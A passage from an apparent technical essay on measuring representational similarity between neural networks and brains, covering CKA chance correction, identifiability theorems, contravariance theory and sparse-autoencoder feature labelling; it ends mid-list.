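A researcher can list rival models instead of confounds and search for stimuli that distinguish between them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced controversial stimuli for this purpose in 2020. A stimulus is controversial between two models if both classify it with high confidence but assign it to different categories, according to a talk abstract from the University of Bristol.

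Such images are rare in ordinary datasets, so the team synthesised them. If the models are differentiable, a researcher can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect their answers. A program can then adjust an image step by step until one model is confident that it shows a 3 and the other that it shows a 7. People then classify the image, and if they mostly answer 7, that is evidence against the first model. The team compared a wide range of networks in this way. The models that best accounted for people's answers on handwritten digits had a generative component, meaning they also modelled how images of each digit arise.

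Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from categories to distances in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. Quite different networks often predict similar distances for typical stimuli, so the researchers synthesised sets of faces for which the networks' predictions differed and compared those predictions with people's judgements of how dissimilar the faces were.

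Unlike a crossed design, this approach can reveal a difference that the researcher hadn't thought of. But it only distinguishes between the models being tested, and the best of them may still be wrong. The images can also look strange, so a model's success or failure on them may not carry over to ordinary photographs. A sensible study of dogs would use both methods.

### Why unrelated systems do not score zero

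Even with well-chosen stimuli, linear CKA scores can be very high by chance. Suppose two systems, each with $d$ units, respond to $n$ stimuli with pure noise. Every entry in their activity matrices $X$ and $Y$ is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

CKA compares the similarity tables $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$. Each diagonal entry compares a stimulus with itself and is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is close to $d$. Each off-diagonal entry compares two different stimuli and is a sum of $d$ products of unrelated numbers, so it averages 0 and has variance $d$.

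When the numerator of CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the $n$ diagonal products contribute about $d^2$ each, and the others cancel out on average, which leaves $nd^2$. The denominator multiplies each table by itself. The diagonal again gives $nd^2$, but the roughly $n^2$ other entries are now squared and can't cancel, so they add about $n^2d$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

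This ignores centring, which makes little difference when $n$ is large. For systems with different numbers of units, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the more general form

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_X)(1+n/d_Y)}}$$

Two unrelated layers of 4,096 units, compared on 60 animal words, would score about 0.99 if their activity were pure noise. Real activity usually varies much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score. We can allow for this by replacing $d$ with an effective number of dimensions,

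$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 count as 1.2 dimensions. If each of the 4,096-unit layers had 50 effective dimensions, the chance score on 60 words would still be about 0.45.

The chance score in the numerator comes only from the diagonals, which contain no information about how the stimuli relate to one another. A debiased version of CKA leaves them out and makes a small further adjustment, so its score averages about zero for unrelated systems. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe note that the biased version has continued to appear in publications. They recommend the debiased one, along with controls using random and shuffled data.

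Shared nearest neighbours have a much lower chance score. Here the score is the fraction of each stimulus's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two systems share. If the systems are unrelated, the second system's neighbours are a random choice of $k$ from the other $n-1$ stimuli. Each of the first system's neighbours then has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among them, so this is also the expected score, regardless of the number of units. RSA's chance score is also near zero, because RSA leaves out the diagonal and its correlation subtracts each table's average distance.

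The table gives the expected chance scores for 1,024 stimuli.

| Units in each system | Linear CKA | Shared neighbours, $k=10$ | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 | about 0 |

A comparison of small and large models on the same stimuli can therefore show CKA rising with size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that CKA also rises when two systems share a fixed amount of signal, approaching 1 as the number of units grows and the number of stimuli stays the same.

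### Taking the best layer

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models should correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs. Suppose chance scores average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single pair would usually score between 0.06 and 0.14, but the best of 768 independent pairs would score about 0.16.

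The inflation grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs of layers. It is also smaller in practice than in this example, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and so their scores are not independent. But deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is still more likely to occur by chance. When Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of artificial models from pure noise, the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

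### Correcting by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring what the same analysis gives when the stimuli no longer match. In outline:

1. Compute the score that the study will report. If that is the best score over all pairs of layers, compute all of them and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the stimulus labels of one model, so that its response to a dog might now be paired with the other model's response to a staircase. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
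3. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
4. Do this many times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the threshold that cuts off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the threshold is the 191st from the bottom.
6. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

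With $s$ for the real score and $\tau$ for the threshold, the corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.55 if the threshold is 0.12, but only 0.17 if the threshold is 0.52. The shuffles also give a p-value of (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of shuffles and k is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

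Shuffling works because it leaves each model's activity unchanged, including the number of units and the distribution of responses, and breaks only the correspondence between the two models' responses. It needs no formula for the chance score, so it can be used with any similarity measure. For CKA, its results closely agree with those of the debiased version. It is also fast, as 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA on an older graphics card.

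The researcher has to repeat the choice of layers in every shuffle, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the best corrected score would still inflate the result. The method also assumes that the stimuli are interchangeable. If they include ten frames from each of 50 videos, the researcher should keep each video's frames together and shuffle whole videos.

Shuffling doesn't remove confounds. The network that sorted dogs and cows by background would pass easily, because shuffling the photographs would weaken its match with people. Shuffling dogs only with dogs and cows only with cows would be a stricter test, because to pass it, a network would have to match people on differences among the dogs or among the cows.

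### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These corrections have changed the evidence for a prominent claim about AI models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data for different purposes, and even when some learn only from images and others only from text.

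A photograph of a dog on a lead and a sentence about that dog have a common cause, so a model of images and a model of text are learning about the same world. In support of the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues give several reasons why this should lead to similar representations. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one task well. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which makes large models less likely to each settle on a different complicated one.

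They also prove convergence in an idealised world, where each event has exactly one image and one description. Some models learn by telling things that occur together from things that don't. In this world, such a model ends up with representations $f$ that satisfy

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

The left side is the similarity between the representations of $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is a constant. The fraction is how often $a$ and $b$ occur together, relative to how often they would if they were unrelated. If dogs and leads occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, they do so in both the pictures and the descriptions, so both models learn the same similarity. Real data on colours offer some support. Huh and colleagues derived one set of distances between colours from how often the colours occur together in images, and another from language models.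 Both sets roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

Their larger experiments measured similarity by shared nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Other experiments compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. Language models that predicted text better shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. More detailed captions increased the overlap, as the hypothesis predicts, since they contain more of the information in the picture.

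Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some information is available to only one kind of model. For example, no picture fully conveys a belief in freedom of speech. They also point out that the agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With lists of ten neighbours, this means the two models' lists share between one and two neighbours. That is well above the chance level of 0.01 for a single pair of layers, but far from a shared model of reality.

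#### The same comparison after correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and captions, 12 language models and 17 vision models, or 204 pairs of models. Like Huh and colleagues, they used the best pair of layers. They measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after the shuffling correction. The figures below are these correlations, not the similarity scores.

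| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

More capable language models tend to be wider and deeper, so their CKA scores would rise even without real convergence. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in measures of overall arrangement largely disappears once they correct for this. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the 204 pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 12 language models. The result for debiased CKA is stronger evidence because it shows no trend after the best layer is also taken into account.

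After the correction, all 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance, in both overall arrangement and shared neighbours. More capable language models still shared more neighbours with vision models, and larger video models showed the same pattern. The neighbour results are also closest to the evidence Huh and colleagues originally relied on. They counted neighbours partly because their first attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend, and they argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

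Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on which items are close neighbours. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because two systems with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true. They also suggest that the models have the same neighbours but differ in how close those neighbours are, because a version of CKA sensitive only to very small distances showed no significant match after correction. This evidence is less convincing, because that version's raw scores were close to 1 for all the models, which left little room to detect a real match.

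The language models in the comparison date from 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't show whether today's much more capable models agree on more than which items are neighbours. It also doesn't show which features make two items neighbours. A language model and a vision model might both put football pictures near each other because of the topic, without agreeing about anything finer. Shuffling the pictures within each topic would help test this. The comparison is only between models, so even perfect agreement would not by itself show that they have human concepts.

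### When too few units hide a match

Chance correction guards against scores that are too high, but scores in neuroscience can also be too low. An experimenter records from a few hundred of the many neurons in a brain region, and two samples from the same region can look different simply because they contain different neurons. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA doesn't correct for this. Its expected value is approximately

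$$\text{true CKA}\times\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}}\times\sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons in the two samples, and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the full populations. Suppose a region has 100 effective dimensions. Two samples of 50 neurons from it would score about 0.34, although the true value is 1. With 500 neurons in each sample, the score would be about 0.83. Showing the animal more pictures wouldn't help, because the missing information is in the neurons that nobody recorded.

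Chun and colleagues derived a CKA estimator that corrects for the limited number of neurons as well as stimuli. Sampling only some of the neurons lowers CKA because the denominator compares each population with itself, which includes multiplying each recorded neuron's responses by themselves. The new estimator removes those terms, much as debiased CKA removes comparisons of a stimulus with itself.

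They tested the new estimator on recordings from two monkeys that had viewed thousands of photographs, with about 1,000 electrodes in each animal across V1, V4 and IT. When they split the electrodes in one region of one animal into two groups, the true score should have been 1 on average. The older estimators gave scores well below 1, and the size of the gap depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one came close to 1 even with very few. When they compared the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT.

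Relative to how well the monkeys matched each other, two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, were about equally close to all three regions. The networks matched IT less well than V1, but the monkeys also matched each other less well in IT, by a similar factor, so the lower raw match doesn't by itself show that the networks are worse models of IT.

The shuffling correction can't detect this problem, because it estimates how high a score could be by chance, not how much similarity the recording missed. A simple check is to split the recorded neurons into two random halves and score one against the other. If the halves score only 0.4, a score of 0.3 between the region and a model is weak evidence that the region and the model differ. Researchers comparing two artificial networks can avoid the problem by recording every unit, but not if they keep only a sample to save memory.

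## When matching behaviour guarantees matching representations

Every comparison so far has depended on the stimuli and units that a researcher happened to sample. A proof that any two systems that behave alike must have matching representations could remove that dependence. A researcher could then infer the match from behaviour, which is much easier to observe than brain activity. Researchers have proved results of this kind for pairs of artificial networks, and some of them expect the results to extend to brains.

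### Scores built from two vectors

A language model scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. Its last layer turns the text so far, $x$, into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, and a table holds another list of the same length, $g(y)$, for each word $y$. The score of a word is the product of the two lists: multiply them number by number and add up. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

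$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Suppose $f=(1,2)$ and $g=(3,1)$, so the score is 3 + 2 = 5. We can build a second model by doubling the first number in every input vector and halving the second, and doing the reverse to every output vector. The pair becomes $(2,1)$ and $(1.5,2)$, and the score is still 5. The scores of all other pairs also stay the same, so the two models assign the same probabilities to every word after every text.

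Their representations are quite different, as three short texts show. The last column gives the score of the word "stopped", whose output vector is $g$.

| Text so far | First model | Second model | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| The cat | (1, 6) | (2, 3) | 9 |
| The car | (4, 2) | (8, 1) | 14 |

The dog is closer to the car (a distance of 3) than to the cat (4) in the first model, but closer to the cat (2) than to the car (6) in the second. The angles between the vectors also change. RSA with straight-line distances gives a correlation of only 0.07 between the models, even though they behave identically. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine distances or angles, so it can't establish that a network places dogs where people do.

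### What equal behaviour does fix

The second model is a linear transformation of the first. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this is the only freedom left, provided the outputs are varied enough. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the input vectors of two models, each with $M$ numbers. If the models give the same probability to every output for every input, then

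$$f(x)=A\,f'(x)$$

for some invertible matrix $A$, which is the same for every input.

The proviso is the diversity condition. In words, the differences between output vectors must point in enough directions to fill the whole space. In symbols, there must be $M+1$ outputs $y_0,\dots,y_M$ for which the matrix

$$L=\big[\,g(y_1)-g(y_0),\;\dots,\;g(y_M)-g(y_0)\,\big]$$

is invertible, and the same must hold for the matrix $L'$ that the second model's vectors form.

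To prove this, we divide the probability of $y_1$ by the probability of $y_0$ and take the logarithm. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves $(g(y_1)-g(y_0))\cdot f(x)$. This value is the same for both models because their probabilities are the same. Each pair of outputs gives one measurement of $f(x)$, and $M$ independent measurements determine all $M$ of its coordinates. Together, these measurements give $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$, and solving for $f(x)$ gives the matrix $A$.

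A model that only chooses between "dog" and "cat" yields a single measurement, so if its last layer has two units, one direction in that layer can vary without affecting behaviour. A classifier with ten categories and 512 units in its last layer fails the condition for the same reason. Language models usually meet it easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible outputs and far fewer dimensions. Roeder and colleagues list GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT among the models their theorem covers. The two networks being compared can have quite different designs up to the last layer, but the theorem applies only to that layer.

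For such a pair, canonical correlation and linear predictivity are both exactly 1, and a linear probe that detects dogs in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. The theorem therefore supports the weakest of the claims about dogs, that an observer can read "dog" out of the activity. It doesn't show that the two models have matching units, because $A$ can mix units.

### Nearly equal behaviour

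Two networks trained separately almost never give exactly the same probabilities, as Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024), in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability*, pointed out. One might hope that nearly equal probabilities would give nearly linear relations between the representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this hope fails for the most common measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

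$$\mathrm{KL}(p,p')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over inputs. It is zero when the two models agree completely. The usual training objective for classifiers and language models amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the model and the data. But each output counts in proportion to its probability, so two models can disagree about very unlikely outputs at almost no cost.

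The proof exploits this by shuffling the outputs. In outline:

1. Give every output a vector of the same length $\rho$, each pointing in its own direction.
2. Place every input so that it points most nearly towards its correct output.
3. Make a second model by permuting the output vectors among the labels, and move each input along with its correct output.
4. Increase $\rho$. Both models become more confident in the same correct answers, and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The input vectors never change.

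An example with four categories in two dimensions is enough to show how this works. The table gives the position of each category's photographs. Each output vector points in the same direction as its category's photographs and has length $\rho$.

| Category | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

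No linear map takes one arrangement to the other. In the first model, the dog and the car are exact opposites, and any linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second model they are at right angles. With $\rho=3$, both models give the correct category a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. Increasing $\rho$ to 10 raises the probability to 0.9999 and lowers the divergence to 0.0005, but the mean canonical correlation stays at 0.5.

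That figure understates the consequences for concepts. A straight line can separate the animals from the vehicles in the first model but not in the second, because there the dog and cat lie on opposite sides of the origin, as do the car and truck. A researcher with a linear probe would conclude that one model represents "animal" and the other doesn't, although the models' behaviour differs only in how they distribute probabilities below 0.005%.

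Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models whose representations were even less similar. As they lengthened the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

They also looked for the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They cut the last layer down to two dimensions. Photographs of the same category formed clusters. Some neighbouring clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, stayed together whenever the team retrained the network, but others changed places. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had nearly the same loss on test photographs, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

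This is good evidence that equally successful networks can arrange categories differently, but weaker evidence that the theorem's worst case occurs in practice. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, larger than in any of the simulated pairs, so their outputs were not nearly equal. With ten categories in two dimensions, each cluster can also have only a few neighbours, and a wider layer might not impose that limit.

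### Closeness that does carry over

A guarantee needs a measure of closeness that is sensitive to differences in the probabilities of unlikely outputs. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) defined a distance that compares the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, scaled by how much they vary, and takes the largest difference over a set of inputs and outputs. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then a measure of linear dissimilarity between the representations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$.

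The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. For a layer with two dimensions, that threshold is 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. For a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the threshold is 0.0005. The distance may still be informative when the bound isn't useful. In experiments on an artificial classification task, wider networks had smaller distances between them and more similar representations.

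Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler measure with better guarantees. Logits are the scores before the exponential turns them into probabilities. Shift each model's scores so that they average zero for every input. The logit distance $d$ is then the root of the average squared gap between the two models' lists of scores. In the example with four categories, it is $\sqrt{2}\,\rho$, so it grows from 4.2 to 14.1 while the KL divergence is shrinking. The mean canonical correlation between the last layers satisfies

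$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\;\geq\;1-\frac{d^2}{M\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's scores in the weakest of the $M$ directions in which they vary. With $\rho=10$, the first model in the example has $\mu=100$. Any model within a logit distance of 2 from it would have a mean canonical correlation of at least 1 − 4/200 = 0.98.

If the logit distance $d$ between two models is small and a linear probe can recover a concept's probabilities exactly from one of them, then some linear probe on the other can also approximate those probabilities, with an error that depends on $d^2$.

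KL divergence gives a guarantee too if no output ever has a probability below some floor $\tau$, because then

$$d^2\leq\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

But with 50,000 possible words, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence that is tiny by ordinary standards therefore gives no guarantee that the representations are similar.

The team tested the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The teacher had learned to classify bird pictures into 33 classes and to make one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour, readable from its last layer. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher's class probabilities, and others minimised the average gap between their logits and the teacher's.

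| Network | Correct class | Attribute read by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Students trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on logits | 92% | 75% |

Guessing the attribute would give 3%. The students trained on KL divergence had therefore lost almost all the attribute information that a linear probe could find in the teacher, even though they classified the birds slightly better than the teacher did. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from an objective that is easier to optimise. The networks were small, with ten dimensions in the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models. They also note that if a teacher's scores for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, a student that matches them will copy the noise.

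### The case for convergence

The theorems so far cover only the last layer and allow individual units to be mixed together. Yamins and Nayebi defend a much stronger conclusion, building on the contravariance principle that Cao and Yamins proposed informally in 2024. According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so the more alike the solutions must be. If the principle is right, a network and a brain that both solve a hard task will share representations.

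In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove versions of this for networks in which each layer takes weighted sums and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every unit, such as ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. They say two layers agree weakly if a linear map plus a constant takes one layer's activity to the other's, and strongly if each unit in one is a rescaled copy of a unit in the other. Two layers would need to agree strongly to share privileged axes.

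#### Why a bend gives the units away

Weak agreement at one layer doesn't imply strong agreement, as the rotated dog and staircase units showed. But ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units changes its effect. Suppose network A has a dog unit and a staircase unit, and network B has the two 45-degree blends of them. If the staircase value stays at 1 while the dog value rises from −3 to 3, A's dog unit switches on at 0, so activity in A's next layer changes slope there. B's blended units switch at −1 and 1, so its next layer changes slope at those values instead. No linear map can move or remove these bends. If the next layers also agree weakly, their bends must coincide, which means the original units must have matched too.

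This argument works only for units that produce a bend. Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU unit's axis "used" if the task's inputs take the unit both above and below zero and the next layer gives it some weight. A dog unit that is positive for every input passes its value on unchanged, so a rotation could hide it.

Their first theorem turns this into a count. Let $d$ be the number of units in a layer of network A, and let $m$ be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of that architecture could solve the task to a given standard. A harder task has a larger $m$. Suppose A and B agree weakly at this layer and the next, A solves the task to that standard, and the axes being compared are used in both networks. Then

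$$\text{share of A's axes with an exact match in B}\;\geq\;\frac{m}{d}$$

In a layer of 1,000 units, at least 30% of the axes match if the task requires using at least 300 of them, and at least 90% match if it requires 900. When agreement is only approximate, a version of the theorem lowers these minimums by an amount that grows with the square of the error.

#### From the last layer back to the first

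The first theorem assumes weak agreement at two neighbouring layers, which a second set of theorems derives. If two minimal networks agree weakly at their last layer, they must agree strongly at the layer before it, and then at each earlier layer in turn, back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

"Minimal" here means that no unit in a layer is redundant, not that the network is the smallest possible. Each unit must make a nonlinear contribution that the layer's other units can't account for. Two copies of a dog unit break this condition. So can a unit paired with its exact opposite, because the difference between their ReLU outputs is the original value before the ReLU, so the nonlinearity cancels. Some exceptions remain, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

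The theory fits what Thobani and colleagues observed in copies of AlexNet trained from different random starts. At each layer, the copies were close to linear agreement before the nonlinear function, diverged after it, and came back together at the next layer. Transformers are a partial exception. Each block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Weak agreement can spread through this stream, but its individual coordinates need not match. Yamins and Nayebi find matching axes elsewhere in the transformer, in the units inside each block's feedforward layer and in the attention heads. A researcher who wants to compare single units across language models should therefore not use the residual stream.

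Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks, and that the search for the right similarity measure is "a bit moot". Bertram and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits that matched on CKA but divided the task among their units quite differently. These networks are less of a counterexample than they seem, because recognising digits is easy and Yamins and Nayebi's principle allows easy tasks to have many solutions.

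### Whether real networks meet the conditions

Nobody has measured $m$ for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ratio $m/d$ to be moderate or high. They point out that $d$ is the width of one layer, not the total number of weights, and that common widths, such as 768 or 3,072 units in a vision transformer, are modest for the range of things the network has to recognise. Language models also keep getting better at predicting text as they grow, which suggests that training uses the extra units.

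Units can be useful without being necessary, though. The bound depends on the fewest axes a network could use to do the job, and a network may use 3,000 where 500 would have been enough. Researchers could find this minimum by narrowing one layer at a time, retraining, and seeing when performance drops. Yamins and Nayebi suggest experiments of this kind.

Approximation is a more serious problem, because a wide layer can often produce nearly the same output from a quite different set of units, even if no unit in either set is redundant. The exact theorems exclude this case by requiring the last layers to agree perfectly. The approximate version allows for it, using constants that limit how much an error can grow from each layer to the one before. If the error could double at each layer, the squared error could grow about a million times over ten layers. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated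 these constants for any real network, so nobody can yet say how close two last layers must be before the theorem implies anything about the first. They also leave open whether training makes the rare exceptions more likely.

### Better performance without a better brain fit

If hard tasks force convergence, networks that do better on a task the brain also solves should resemble the brain more closely. Earlier studies found this pattern, and Yamins and Nayebi treat it as one of the main facts to explain. Linsley and colleagues found that it no longer holds for vision.

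On Brain-Score, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard photograph-sorting test, predicted recordings from IT cortex better, up to an accuracy of about 70%. At that point, the best networks explained roughly half of the variance in the recordings. Beyond it, more accurate networks predicted IT less well. A second comparison covered hundreds of networks from a public library and used a different set of IT recordings. Of these networks, 111 classified objects as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

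Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks rely on different features from people. They had asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object, and compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then fell steeply as the networks came to rely on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. When they trained networks to attend to the parts people had marked, the networks predicted IT better.

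Other studies find a plateau rather than a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. As they increased the computing power used for training, the match to neural recordings levelled off at about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The match to behaviour, measured by whether the networks confused the same objects as primates do, kept rising, and the fitted curve approaches 1. If these trends continue, networks will become nearly indistinguishable from primates on this test while their activity stays about as far from the brain's as it is now.

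Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the comparison to eight sets of recordings. Among networks with at least 40% accuracy, the more accurate ones still matched the brain better, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.72 for the two collections of training photographs. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) also reports a positive relationship with diminishing returns for both vision and language models.

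These correlations don't refute Linsley and colleagues, because the 40% cut-off includes many networks below their 70% turning point. Gokce and colleagues provide better evidence against a general decline. They checked their curves against 12 larger networks from the public library that Linsley and colleagues used, and these networks followed the plateau. On present evidence, better performance mostly no longer improves the fit, and whether the fit then falls depends on the networks and recordings. Some of the plateau may also come from the measure, since Höfling and colleagues found that the best models already predict one person's brain about as well as another person's brain does.

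Defenders of contravariance can reasonably reply that the theorems compare two solutions to the same task, and that primate vision didn't evolve to sort photographs from the internet. A network that recognises boats by the water around them has solved a different problem. This reply saves the principle but makes it harder to use, because any mismatch can be put down to the wrong choice of task unless someone can state in advance which task the brain is solving and how hard it is.

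A small result from Gokce and colleagues also suggests that training on the usual task does not fully determine a network's representations. When they trained a vision transformer on brain recordings as well as photographs, its average match to the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

### What follows about people

Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that a language model's representations match ours up to a linear map, even if the model predicts human writing very well. First, training brings the model close to human text in KL divergence, which the permuted outputs show is too weak to guarantee matching representations. Second, the text comes from millions of writers, whose combined habits needn't match anyone's mind. Third, the theorem relates two systems that both compute their probabilities from products of $f$ and $g$, and nobody has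 shown that a person does this.

A researcher could fit such a model to one person's choices, for example by asking them many times which word best completes a sentence. If the fitted model met the diversity condition and had the same outputs and number of dimensions as the network, the theorems would relate the network to the fitted model. But only recordings or interventions could show whether anything in the person's brain corresponds to the fitted vectors.

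The logit-distance result is the most useful of these theorems for comparing two networks. Suppose a company replaces one language model with another that has the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions in its last layer. If the logit distance between them is small enough for the bound to be informative, a linear probe for "dog" that works on the old model's last layer has a close counterpart on the new one, though the company may have to refit the probe. The result doesn't cover probes on middle layers, because Nielsen and colleagues prove it only for the last layer.

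Contravariance would support stronger conclusions about people if its conditions held. The brain would have to be close enough to a layered network like those in the proofs, have no redundant units, and solve the same hard task as the artificial network. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours brains without redundancy because they save energy, but they treat this as an open question. Even if the brain met all these conditions, the theorem would establish only that its units correspond to the network's. Two matched units might each respond to both dogs and doormats, so a researcher would still have to find out what they represent.

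## Checking features labelled as human concepts

When researchers say that a network has a "dog" feature, they have usually found a direction in its activity and named it. Some start from the human concept and train a linear probe to find a direction that matches it. Others train a sparse autoencoder, which extracts thousands of directions without labels, and name them afterwards. With either method, researchers can find directions that fit convincing names even in an untrained network.

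### How a direction gets its name

To build a dog probe, a researcher labels inputs "dog" or "not dog" and trains the probe to tell them apart from a layer's activity. The probe's weights define the "dog" direction. Because the labels fix the category in advance, the probe can't reveal a different category that the network uses instead. If the network groups dogs and wolves together, the researcher still gets a "dog" direction, and won't notice the problem unless the "not dog" examples include wolves.

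Sparse autoencoders rest on the idea that a network stores more features than it has units, each as a direction in its activity, with only a few active at a time. An encoder turns the activity $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from the list:

$$z=f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets negative values to zero, and each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

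$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

so the features have to reproduce the activity while staying mostly inactive. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features for each input.

No human category has entered so far. The names usually come from a language model, because a dictionary can have more than 100,000 features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, follow a typical procedure:

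1. Pick a feature and collect up to 15 passages that activate it most strongly.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what the passages have in common.
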